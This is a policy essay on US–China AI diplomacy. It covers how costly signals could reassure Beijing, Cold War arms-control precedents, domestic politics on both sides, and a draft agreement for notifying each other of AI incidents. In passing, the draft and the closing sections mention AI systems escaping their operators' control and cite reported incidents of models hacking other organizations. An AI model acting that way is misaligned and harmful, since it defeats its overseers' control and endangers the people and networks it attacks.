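Suppose the United States does something that 80 percent of sincere governments would do but only 20 percent of insincere ones. Of 100 possible governments, 70 are insincere, and 14 of those would act. The other 30 are sincere, and 24 of those would act. Insincere governments are therefore 14 of the 38 that act, so suspicion should fall from 70 percent to about 37 percent.

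How far a gesture lowers suspicion here depends only on how many times more likely sincere governments are to make it than insincere ones. If 20 percent of sincere governments and 5 percent of insincere ones would act, seeing the act still lowers suspicion to 37 percent. A gesture that Congress usually blocks can therefore be as convincing as an easy one, provided that Congress obstructs both kinds of government equally. But China learns more from inaction when the gesture is easy. Suspicion then rises to 90 percent, compared with about 73 percent when Congress usually blocks the gesture. An American advocate should hesitate to call an easy gesture a test of good faith unless the government is going to make it.

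Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending money up front, as when they mobilize troops, or they can tie their hands so that breaking their word would hurt them later, for example because voters would punish them. Money spent on a joint testing center would be a sunk cost. A public promise to Congress would tie leaders' hands, at least if Congress cared whether it was kept.

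A signal can reassure only if sending it would hurt a hostile government more than a friendly one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy players are. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate this with a simple game. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 for cheating a cooperator, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 for being cheated. A hostile player gets 2 for cheating a cooperator and 1 if both cooperate.

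Let t be the chance that the other player is benign, and assume that benign players cooperate and hostile ones cheat. For a benign player, cooperating is worth 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, and refusing is worth t, so cooperating is better when t is above one half. The Chinese officials in the example initially put t at 0.30 and would refuse. After the costly act, they put it at 0.63 and would cooperate.

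The game has two rounds, and players can use the first to signal their intentions. If too little is at stake in that round, hostile players cooperate too, hoping to cheat later. If too much is at stake, benign players don't dare to cooperate. Kydd argues that there is always some level in between at which only benign players cooperate, however deep the initial distrust.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them students, play the game for money. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest, so a cooperative move was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round after intermediate stakes, as the theory predicts. But when players knew that the other had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, close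 to the 30 percent trust in the example, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even after intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar aren't Chinese officials, but the result is a reason not to expect much from a single gesture.

### Kennedy's halt and Gorbachev's

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States to begin reducing tensions when neither side trusts the other. As the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* explains, the United States would take a small conciliatory step on its own, safe enough to risk but clear enough for the adversary to notice. If the adversary responded in kind, the next step would be bigger. If not, the United States could reverse the step with little loss. But an insincere government could reverse its step just as easily, so a safe step is less convincing than a risky one.

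President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and within two months the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. Washington and Moscow also made matching cuts in military budgets and in the production of material for warheads. The Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had given both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement, so Kennedy's announcement was not the only cause.

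Mikhail Gorbachev had much less success at first. In April 1985 he stopped deploying medium-range missiles and asked the United States to do the same in Europe. Reagan refused because a freeze would lock in a large Soviet advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. American officials could keep this refusal in mind if China makes the same argument against a freeze on AI.

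That August, Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Time magazine reported that the Reagan administration dismissed this as a propaganda ploy until December, when he offered to admit American inspectors if Washington joined the halt. "Suddenly, the Administration began listening," Time wrote. The Soviet Union had refused such inspections for 25 years, so the offer was much harder to dismiss as a trick than a halt that Moscow could end at any time.

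The United States kept testing throughout the Soviet moratorium. When Gorbachev extended it in August 1986, FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign media, judged that he was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in the West. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

Gorbachev's plan of January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000 also divided the Reagan administration. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "largely unhelpful and propagandistic," while Reagan wanted a serious response. "If it is a publicity stunt it will be revealed by them," he wrote in his diary. The skeptics were partly right, because the Soviet officers who drafted the plan thought the Americans would almost certainly reject it and expected a propaganda victory. Gorbachev took it more seriously. Chinese analysts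 could likewise misjudge an American proposal if they assume that the president and the officials who drafted it have the same motives.

American beliefs eventually changed. Between 1986 and 1988 the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in a treaty on medium-range missiles, freed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, let more Jews emigrate and loosened censorship. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. Scholars disagree about whether the military concessions or the domestic reforms did more to change his mind.

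One advantage of Gorbachev's reforms as a signal was that he wanted them whatever Washington did, so he didn't have to worry about being cheated, while a Soviet leader of the old type would have hated them. Safety rules for American AI companies could have the same advantage. But the comparison is limited, because Gorbachev badly needed relief from the arms race, and no American president has felt a similar need for relief from the competition over chips.

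*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examined three cases of governments judging an adversary's intentions. It found that leaders were often swayed by vivid impressions and could ignore costly signals, while intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities. An American government may therefore need more than one kind of signal. For example, a tour of a testing laboratory might impress a vice-premier, but analysts in Beijing will want to see the chip export rules.

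### What *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes

The United States would find it harder to reassure rivals if its AI became powerful enough to dominate every other country. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how it could convince them that it wouldn't use such AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling." They aren't sure that so large an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed it was might start a war to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear escalation.

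Reassuring China is difficult for two reasons. A penalty for breaking its commitments that looks huge today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. And a government that is sincere today may lose an election, or change its mind once it is able to dominate.

Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal and a fifth approach, which removes the option of trampling altogether.

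| Approach | Example | How they rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs, paid now | Money for making AI models follow published rules | Poor, because an aggressive government would pay too |
| Installment costs, paid later whatever happens | Continuing to fund that work | Poor, for the same reason |
| Tied hands, paid only if the promise is broken | A public pledge backed by stronger congressional oversight | Useful, but probably not enough alone |
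| Reducible costs, recovered if the promise is kept | Chips held abroad, which the United States would forfeit | Among the more promising, but the stakes may have to be enormous |
| Foreclosure guarantees | AI systems that can't help with an attack | Fully reassuring if rivals could verify them, which nobody yet knows how to do |

A numerical example illustrates the case against sunk costs. Suppose the United States would lose 50 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain 100 from domination. A restrained government would give up as much as 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 150, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. Tied hands can work even on an aggressive government, but only if it would lose at least 100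 by breaking its promise.

Sunk costs may impress people more than this suggests. In experiments reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found that high costs of all four kinds can make a signal more credible. Reducible costs could do so even when low, which supports Patell and Guest's interest in them.

For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures:

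- regular diplomacy, to keep renewing the reassurance as governments change;
- respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how American AI models should behave;
- officials with a record of restraint in the jobs that matter;
- more congressional oversight of secret weapons programs, covert action and first strikes.

They warn that new rules for AI weapons could backfire by giving the impression that such weapons are on the way. They also consider hardware that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities, but it might take several years to develop.

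Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and systems that would automatically disable American assets after an American first strike. Another is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. That would put American companies in much the same position as Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

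They answer the charge that restraint is a concession by saying that its purpose is to protect the United States from a terrible war. A government only has to decide that keeping the ability to dominate its rivals isn't worth that risk. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war against the Soviet Union.

This is a good reply when the alternative is war, but it is weaker in a dispute over chips. China isn't threatening to attack anyone over export controls, and many American officials think slowing Chinese AI is worth some friction. An American who defends a gesture on chips would have to show that it would lead China to cooperate against dangers that Americans also face.

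Reassuring China about containment is in one way easier than reassuring it about domination. Keeping a rival a few months behind is worth much less than dominating it, so a smaller sacrifice could deter a government from offering false reassurance. But it is also harder, because China can judge Washington by its existing export controls instead of guessing how it might behave in the future.

### Which signals would cost a containment policy most?

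The table ranks six actions by how much a government that wanted containment would lose by taking them. The ratios are guesses, and the order is more reliable than the numbers. Each row starts from a 70 percent suspicion that containment is the aim.

| Act | Times likelier from a sincere government | Suspicion afterwards | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable limits on export controls | 6 | 28% | Congress would have to narrow its own law |
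| Binding American developers first | 4 | 37% | Needs a law, and may reduce the American lead |
| Chinese observers at American tests | 3 | 44% | Company secrets and export law |
| Neutral observers at American tests | 2 | 54% | Companies have to agree |
| No new controls around talks | 1.5 | 61% | Emergencies, and Congress can act on its own |
| Exempting safety research and easing visas | 1.2 | 66% | Security screening |

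**Limits on export controls** come first only if someone can enforce them. Merely stating that the controls serve narrow security purposes would do almost nothing to reassure China, partly because US officials have said otherwise. In September 2022, weeks before the first broad chip controls, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

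A serious limit on export controls would require officials to name the military or catastrophic danger that each control addresses. Each control would expire after, say, two years unless officials showed that it was still needed, and companies could challenge it in court. Under such a rule, the administration would have had to explain in November why a cluster of about 760 H200 chips was dangerous. But the 2018 law behind the controls treats American leadership in technology as a matter of national security and exempts the controls from most court review. A president could publish narrower limits on their use without Congress, but the next president could quickly cancel those limits.

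The US could **bind American developers first**, applying a rule at home before asking China to adopt it. Requiring companies to publish safety policies would show very little, because it would slow nobody down. Requiring each model to pass a test before it goes on sale would be more convincing. If each release waited 30 days, American companies would give up at most one month of a lead of perhaps four to nine months, and probably less, since they could keep working in the meantime. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the lead. Even without a new law, he could require such tests of companies that want to sell AI to the government.

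European governments can't show on America's behalf that containment is not the aim. The European Union already imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models, but most of those developers are American or Chinese. Europe has no lead to sacrifice, so it gives up little by imposing these rules.

Washington could invite Chinese **observers** to tests of American models. They would see how well the models perform and where they fail, which a government bent on containment would rather hide. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, so a Chinese engineer at a test might need a license. The US testing center also relies on voluntary agreements with companies, which would worry about their secrets. Starting with an open-weight model would avoid most of these problems but reveal almost nothing. Inviting observers from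 Singapore or Switzerland to a test of an unreleased model seems a better first step. Britain's AI Security Institute could do the same.

**Pausing new controls around talks**, as Xiao has asked, only delays them. An insincere government could comply by issuing its rules a month early, so a pause is more a courtesy than evidence of American aims, though the lack of one in November can't have helped.

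**Research exemptions and visas** are weaker still. The export rules already exclude published research, so an exemption would mostly help with unpublished methods, some of which also make models more capable. Easier visas might appeal to a government that wanted containment, because they would draw Chinese talent to American laboratories. A 2020 presidential proclamation barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with suspected military links, and Congress would probably object if a president relaxed it. Visas for the engineers in a joint working group would still be useful, because the group couldn't meet in the United States without them.

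A president who wanted to start soon would do best to adopt a testing rule for American companies and invite neutral observers to some of the tests. Enforceable limits on chip controls would be a stronger signal, but waiting for Congress to pass them could mean sending no signal.

### How a signal can fail

China could accept the gesture and give nothing back. This matters most for acts that only make sense if China reciprocates, such as giving up a chip control. A testing rule, by contrast, would protect Americans even if Beijing ignored it. When a gesture involves a real loss, the government can follow Osgood and make its next step depend on China's response.

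A later president could also reverse the policy. Suppose China thought there was a 70 percent chance that the current government secretly wanted containment, and a sacrifice by that government lowered this to 37 percent. Suppose also that an insincere government's successor would want containment too, and that a sincere government's successor would have a 40 percent chance of wanting it. The chance of facing a containment policy after the next election is then 62 percent, compared with 82 percent without the sacrifice. The sacrifice still helps, but much less than the fall in suspicion suggests. Laws last longer than executive orders, and some acts can't be undone. For example, if Chinese observers have watched a test, a later president can't take back what they learned.

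China may not need a permanent promise. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. If Chinese models are less than a year behind, a commitment that outlasts one presidential term could be long enough.

Contradictions between agencies can do damage much faster. Suppose the United States does something that a sincere government is four times as likely to do as an insincere one. If another department then does something that an insincere government is four times as likely to do, suspicion returns to 70 percent, where it started. The chip restrictions of November 16 may have cancelled whatever trust the September summit created in this way. The White House could require someone responsible for the AI talks to see every new China rule in advance. That person would also need the authority to object, because the department that led the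 talks had helped write the November rule.

Some observers will explain away any signal. An official who is 99 percent sure that the aim is containment should still be about 96 percent sure after the act in the example. One who thinks an insincere government would be just as likely to do it as a sincere one won't change their view at all. Weinberger was close to that position in 1986. In answer to such critics, Gorbachev asked a group of visiting congressmen why they didn't test his intentions by accepting the proposal. This didn't persuade Weinberger, but a signal can be worth sending if it influences officials who haven't made up their minds, or gives them something to cite against colleagues who have.

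### What China could signal in return

Americans, in turn, suspect that China would sign an agreement and then use it to catch up in secret. A Chinese statement that AI must remain under human control does little to ease this suspicion, since a government planning to cheat would say the same thing. China could do more to ease it by making cheating harder or by giving up something it values.

China's most convincing step would probably be to declare its large data centers, including any that use smuggled chips, though Beijing would want an amnesty for those chips first. Holding back a leading open-weight model because it had failed a safety test would be nearly as convincing, because Chinese companies have gained users and influence by releasing their weights and have twice omitted a promise to stop from their safety commitments.

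China could also stop requiring companies to report software flaws to the government before a fix is ready. A state that wanted those flaws for hacking would lose a valuable source, although outsiders would struggle to confirm that the reports had stopped.

Easier steps would still help a little. Beijing could publish safety results for each new frontier model, which Chinese companies seldom do, or admit neutral observers to a Chinese test on the same terms as the American one. It could also promise in writing that visiting AI researchers won't face exit bans. If Washington had already let observers in, Beijing would find it awkward to refuse, and the Americans would at least learn something if it did.

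## Could the same proposal pass in Washington and still reduce risk?

A proposal that satisfies Beijing also has to pass in Washington, where some of the features that reassure China look like concessions. An agreement to warn each other about AI incidents could probably pass in both capitals, but by itself it would remove only a small part of the risk. Foreign inspections or limits on training would remove more, but currently seem unlikely to pass in either.

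### Two negotiations at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes diplomacy as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators bargain with each other. At the second, each has to win approval at home, which may take a formal vote or just the cooperation of an agency or industry. The home audience can't change the text without reopening the talks, so it has to accept or reject the deal as written. Putnam calls the deals a home audience would approve its "win-set." Agreement is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

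China has a second level too. Putnam notes that approval needn't be democratic, citing the Japanese military's special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. In China, the relevant audience probably includes regulators, security agencies and AI companies. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) finds that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, are skeptical of a slowdown but don't reject it outright.

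A small win-set can help a negotiator. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. But a small win-set also gives the other side a reason to doubt American promises. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which domestic opposition forces it to. The other government may not be able to tell whether the breach was deliberate. If Bessent promised not to impose a sanction and Congress then imposed it, Beijing would probably suspect that the promise had been a trick.

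Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to lift its price controls on oil. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted its own country's part of the deal and used foreign pressure to get it. Someone drafting an AI proposal could therefore ask which officials in each capital want it for their own reasons.

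Incident warnings have some support in both Washington and Beijing. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes an effort within the U.S. administration to monitor AI risks, and cites an April 2026 report that a senator would lead a bipartisan congressional delegation to China.

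Trump's public statements are less helpful. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks on guardrails going ahead while Trump rejected guardrails in public. Putnam thinks leaders can get away with some inconsistency, but "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't." Similarly, a government can be vague about guardrails, but it still has to either send a warning or not.

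### What reassures Beijing can cost support in Washington

| Feature that reassures Beijing | Likely American objection | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese co-authors with a veto | Beijing wrote the rules | American officials explain publicly what the United States gains |
| Domestic evaluators, no foreign inspectors | China would mark its own work | Evaluators independent of the developer, though still not of the state |
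| No limits on open-weight models | Terrorists can download them | Joint research on safeguards, which may not work |
| No sanctions based on incident reports | Smugglers and hackers go free | Each government may still act on its own evidence |
| Endorsement by the UN | Global governance | A vote only to "welcome" the text |
| Limits on export controls | The United States gives up its lead | None that keeps much of the reassurance |

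Equal rules for companies may be an exception, because they could appeal to both Washington and Beijing. Before the September talks, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV said that in discussing AI, China and the United States should separate a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and that Washington should first prove that its rules apply equally to American companies.

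The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States has mostly met the second condition. Washington had restricted the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while its voluntary framework for frontier models exempted Chinese open-weight models. An American supporter could therefore present equal rules as holding Chinese companies to standards that American companies already face.

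"Mostly" is too generous, though, because CCTV also wanted public rules and third-party audits. The administration had kept its framework secret, and the Illinois audit requirement that the center cites doesn't begin until January 2028. Publishing the framework would be an easy way to make the argument more convincing.

### The critics' case

American critics argue that China may gain most from talks that never finish, because a country that is behind benefits whenever its rival holds back. Kimmel reports the view that drawn-out negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which in some fields is almost certainly what Beijing wants. Such negotiations can also make China look responsible while putting off binding rules.

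In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for companies. The pledge included no penalty and no agreed way of deciding who was behind an attack. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Critics can ask why Beijing would keep a promise about training runs inside its own data centers if it broke one about attacks that American companies could sometimes trace.

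A hotline may not help either. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the telephone link between the two defense ministries. Wei refused the call, and his ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere."

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) shows that China has typically been slow to respond to the United States in a crisis. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided, China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours before answering the US ambassador. According to the paper, Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage the United States to take more risks near China.

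Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, is open to talks but wants more from them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes him as seeking agreements that would place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The difference between "some" and "modest" is weak evidence that he wants China to give up more. But he would also tighten export controls to keep the largest possible US lead, so the combined policy would constrain China much more than the United States. He could defend this by saying that Chinese developers publish fewer safety results and release more models that can't be withdrawn, so even an equal standard would require them to change more.

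### Replies to the critics

Talks delay American policy only if Washington lets them. It tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, despite the AI dialogue. But the worry has some basis, since Trump has suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed other restrictions to avoid a quarrel. An expiry date would limit the damage, because talks that had produced nothing would end unless both governments chose to continue. Kimmel adds that American officials, too, may want to talk and do nothing.

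The evidence that the 2015 pledge worked is mixed. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by suspected Chinese groups. The fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't explain all of it. American charges against five Chinese officers, a threat of sanctions and a reorganization of China's military are other plausible causes. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding.

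In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the pledge allowed, but that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. The pledge didn't last, but it may have reduced theft for a couple of years, particularly while Beijing expected to be punished for breaking it. Negotiators shouldn't expect an AI agreement with no consequences for a breach to achieve more than that.

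The unanswered call in 2023 may not have breached the 2008 agreement behind the telephone link. Fortune (2023) reports that the agreement gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond. Two days is far too long when an AI agent is attacking a power grid, but a better agreement could require a faster response.

The link has also worked. In the fall of 2020, General Mark Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump wasn't planning to provoke a crisis before the election. Beijing feared an attack and wanted to know more, whereas in a 2023 call it would have had to explain its balloon. Two cases are very little evidence, but they suggest that China will accept a warning about a danger to itself and avoid a call in which it expects a complaint.

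MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, reply to McGuire that technical officials should use the dialogue to compare tests and safeguards, not to negotiate. Each country would adopt its own safety measures in "parallel," without making them depend on the other's. Red lines could come later, once the two sides had built some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models out of the talks, which would remove most of what Congress might attack.

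Parallel action suits steps that each country would take anyway, but not a slowdown. On September 8, Bessent said, "We can't pause," because "the Chinese won't pause." If each country will hold back only if the other does, parallel action doesn't assure either of them that the other will. MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right to begin with it, but McGuire is right that the two governments would have to negotiate any serious limits. However, his own terms give China little reason to agree.

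### When a weak agreement helps

Drafters usually win signatures by removing requirements. Suppose a proposal requires testing before release, a delay for any model that fails, outside evaluators, and an exchange of results. Beijing might object to the exchange of results, Washington to the compulsory delay, and companies in both countries to the outside evaluators. If drafters removed whatever met an objection, the governments could end up signing a promise to discuss testing, which would change nothing unless somebody acted on the discussion.

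The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests shows the benefit and the drawback of such cuts. President Kennedy had wanted to ban all tests, but the United States demanded seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors and the Soviet Union offered three. The two sides left underground tests out of the treaty, so no inspectors were necessary, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Radioactive fallout declined greatly, but public pressure for a full ban declined too, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. A treaty banning all tests didn't open for signature until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

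Rules on announcing military exercises got stronger over time. In Helsinki in 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries agreed to voluntarily announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days, made it mandatory and accepted inspections that no country could refuse. Gorbachev's willingness to accept inspections was essential, but the Helsinki text also helped because it set numbers that later negotiators could tighten and provided for follow-up meetings.

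*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the US–China incident channel to these Cold War confidence-building measures. The channel could reduce misunderstandings, but it wouldn't restrain AI development and has no enforcement or verification. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) is more concerned with the risk that weak steps will replace strong ones, and describes the September summit as a possible "fatal blunder" that put ceremony ahead of action.

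Simple arithmetic shows when to accept the weak version. Suppose a strong agreement would cut catastrophic risk by 30 percent but has only a 5 percent chance of success. Its expected benefit is 1.5 percent. A weak agreement, available now, would cut the risk by 1 percent. If p is the remaining chance of the strong agreement, the weak one is worth signing when

1 + 30p > 1.5,

which means when p stays above about 1.7 percent. The weak agreement could destroy almost two thirds of the strong one's chances and still be worth having. But if the weak agreement does nothing by itself, any reduction in those chances makes it harmful.

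### A notification agreement, worked through

Karson and Koh propose a voluntary arrangement, run by civilian agencies, for the planned incident channel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add regular meetings and a review after each incident, modeled on the two militaries' maritime talks. The draft below borrows from both proposals, but its deadlines are invented.

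| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system escapes its operator's control and has entered, or could enter, networks in the other country; or a non-state group steals a frontier model's weights, or uses AI to attack infrastructure or make a biological or chemical weapon |
| Contents | When the incident began, what the system is doing, which networks it has reached, how defenders can recognize it, and whether anyone can stop it |
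| Left out | Model weights, training methods, chips, and company names unless the recipient needs them |
| Who answers | A duty officer and an engineer, at all hours, in each country |
| Deadlines | Six hours for the company to tell its government; six more for the government to send a notice; one hour to acknowledge it; 24 hours to answer technical questions |
| Rehearsal | A test message every day, a staffed drill every month and two crisis exercises a year |
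| Review | A meeting within 60 days of each incident; the agreement expires after two years unless both sides renew it |

**The trigger** is lower than the one Karson and Koh suggest. They would limit notices to events that endanger life or property and require "an urgent large-scale response." The runaway attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, although another country would want to know about such an event. A very high threshold could also leave the staff with nothing to do for years.

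*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that developers test models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals and plan a response for each threshold. Sending a notice whenever a model crossed a threshold would give earlier warning. But it would also reveal to a rival what an unreleased model can do, so the draft leaves out test results.

The draft also excludes the distillation of American models. Washington regards this as theft, but Beijing could fairly call it the "technological competition" that CCTV wanted to keep separate. The draft doesn't cover deliberate attacks by either government. Because people may not know at first who is responsible, a notice describes what the system is doing without assigning blame.

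**The people who answer** would be civilians, because China tends to cut military contacts first in a dispute. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, supported by CAISI, and China's foreign ministry, supported by its internet regulator. This makes sense because the State Department already runs the American end of a nuclear notification center, and CAISI and the Chinese regulator have the technical expertise. But a civilian channel would miss accidents with AI weapons, which the hotline proposed in Lawfare was meant to cover. Godek and Elmgren suggest adapting existing defense channels for those accidents.

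The notices would be in writing. Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese officials can't respond to foreigners until the top leaders decide what to say, which may take days. They cite the risk researcher Christian Ruhl's suggestion to let a recipient acknowledge a message without replying to it. A Chinese duty officer could then confirm within an hour that the warning had arrived, without committing anyone.

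The reporting deadlines may be harder for Washington to meet than for Beijing. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report major security incidents within hours. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Unless American companies promised to report sooner, Washington could miss a deadline because it didn't yet know about the incident. Beijing might mistake this involuntary defection for a cover-up.

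**Protection from sanctions** needs precise wording:

> Neither government will use a notice, or information it has only from a notice, as grounds for sanctions, export restrictions or criminal charges. Either may act on evidence it obtained independently. A sender that knowingly gives false information loses this protection.

American aviation has a similar rule. NASA collects safety reports from pilots as a neutral party, and the aviation regulator agrees not to use them for enforcement, except for crimes or accidents. The two governments would have no neutral party between them, and Beijing might doubt any American claim to have found the same evidence elsewhere. A president could bind his own agencies but not Congress, and American negotiators should say so before Beijing signs.

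The second sentence of the clause addresses a fear in Washington that China could attack an American company, report the attack as an accident and escape punishment. Even then, the victim could act on whatever its own investigators found.

**The rehearsals** would show whether the channel works on an ordinary day. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline tested it every hour. If China answered all 12 monthly drills in a year, the failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A year of daily test messages without a failure would lower that limit below 1 percent. Neither the drills nor the test messages would show much about political will, so one of the two annual exercises should come without warning. If one side started skipping drills during a dispute, the other would at least know not to rely on the channel.

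### How each capital would read the draft

A skeptic in Congress could object that American companies have more frontier models and would probably have more incidents to report, so the United States would tell China more than it learned in return. That may well be true at first. But OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed incidents from July in which their models hacked other organizations, so China would often learn from an official notice only slightly earlier what would become public anyway. The draft would not require a treaty vote, slow any laboratory or change any chip rule, though its protection clause would be vulnerable, more so than any other part.

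Beijing would probably accept the draft, which offers equal duties, no inspectors and a list of dangers too narrow to cover ordinary competition. But it might not use the channel promptly. It could still see the channel as a way for American companies to take risks and send a warning when something goes wrong. Chinese officials would also hesitate to report that a Chinese company had lost control of a model.

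The channel would reduce only a narrow risk. It could help defenders act sooner and make either government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, but it would not make incidents less likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of an incident that could cause such a mistake, and that one in 20 of these would lead to a dangerous escalation, for a yearly escalation risk of 0.5 percent. If the channel works 60 percent of the time, and prevents half of the escalations when it does, the risk falls to 0.35 percent. These numbers are guesses, but a reduction of that size would justify the cost of a few dozen staff.

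The review meetings could reduce that chance. After each incident, the government that sent the notice would explain what the developer had changed and which test might have caught the fault. Both governments would then state publicly whether their developers have to run that test before release. Both might sign because neither would have to adopt the test. A later agreement could make it compulsory, as the Stockholm negotiators did when they required countries to announce military exercises.
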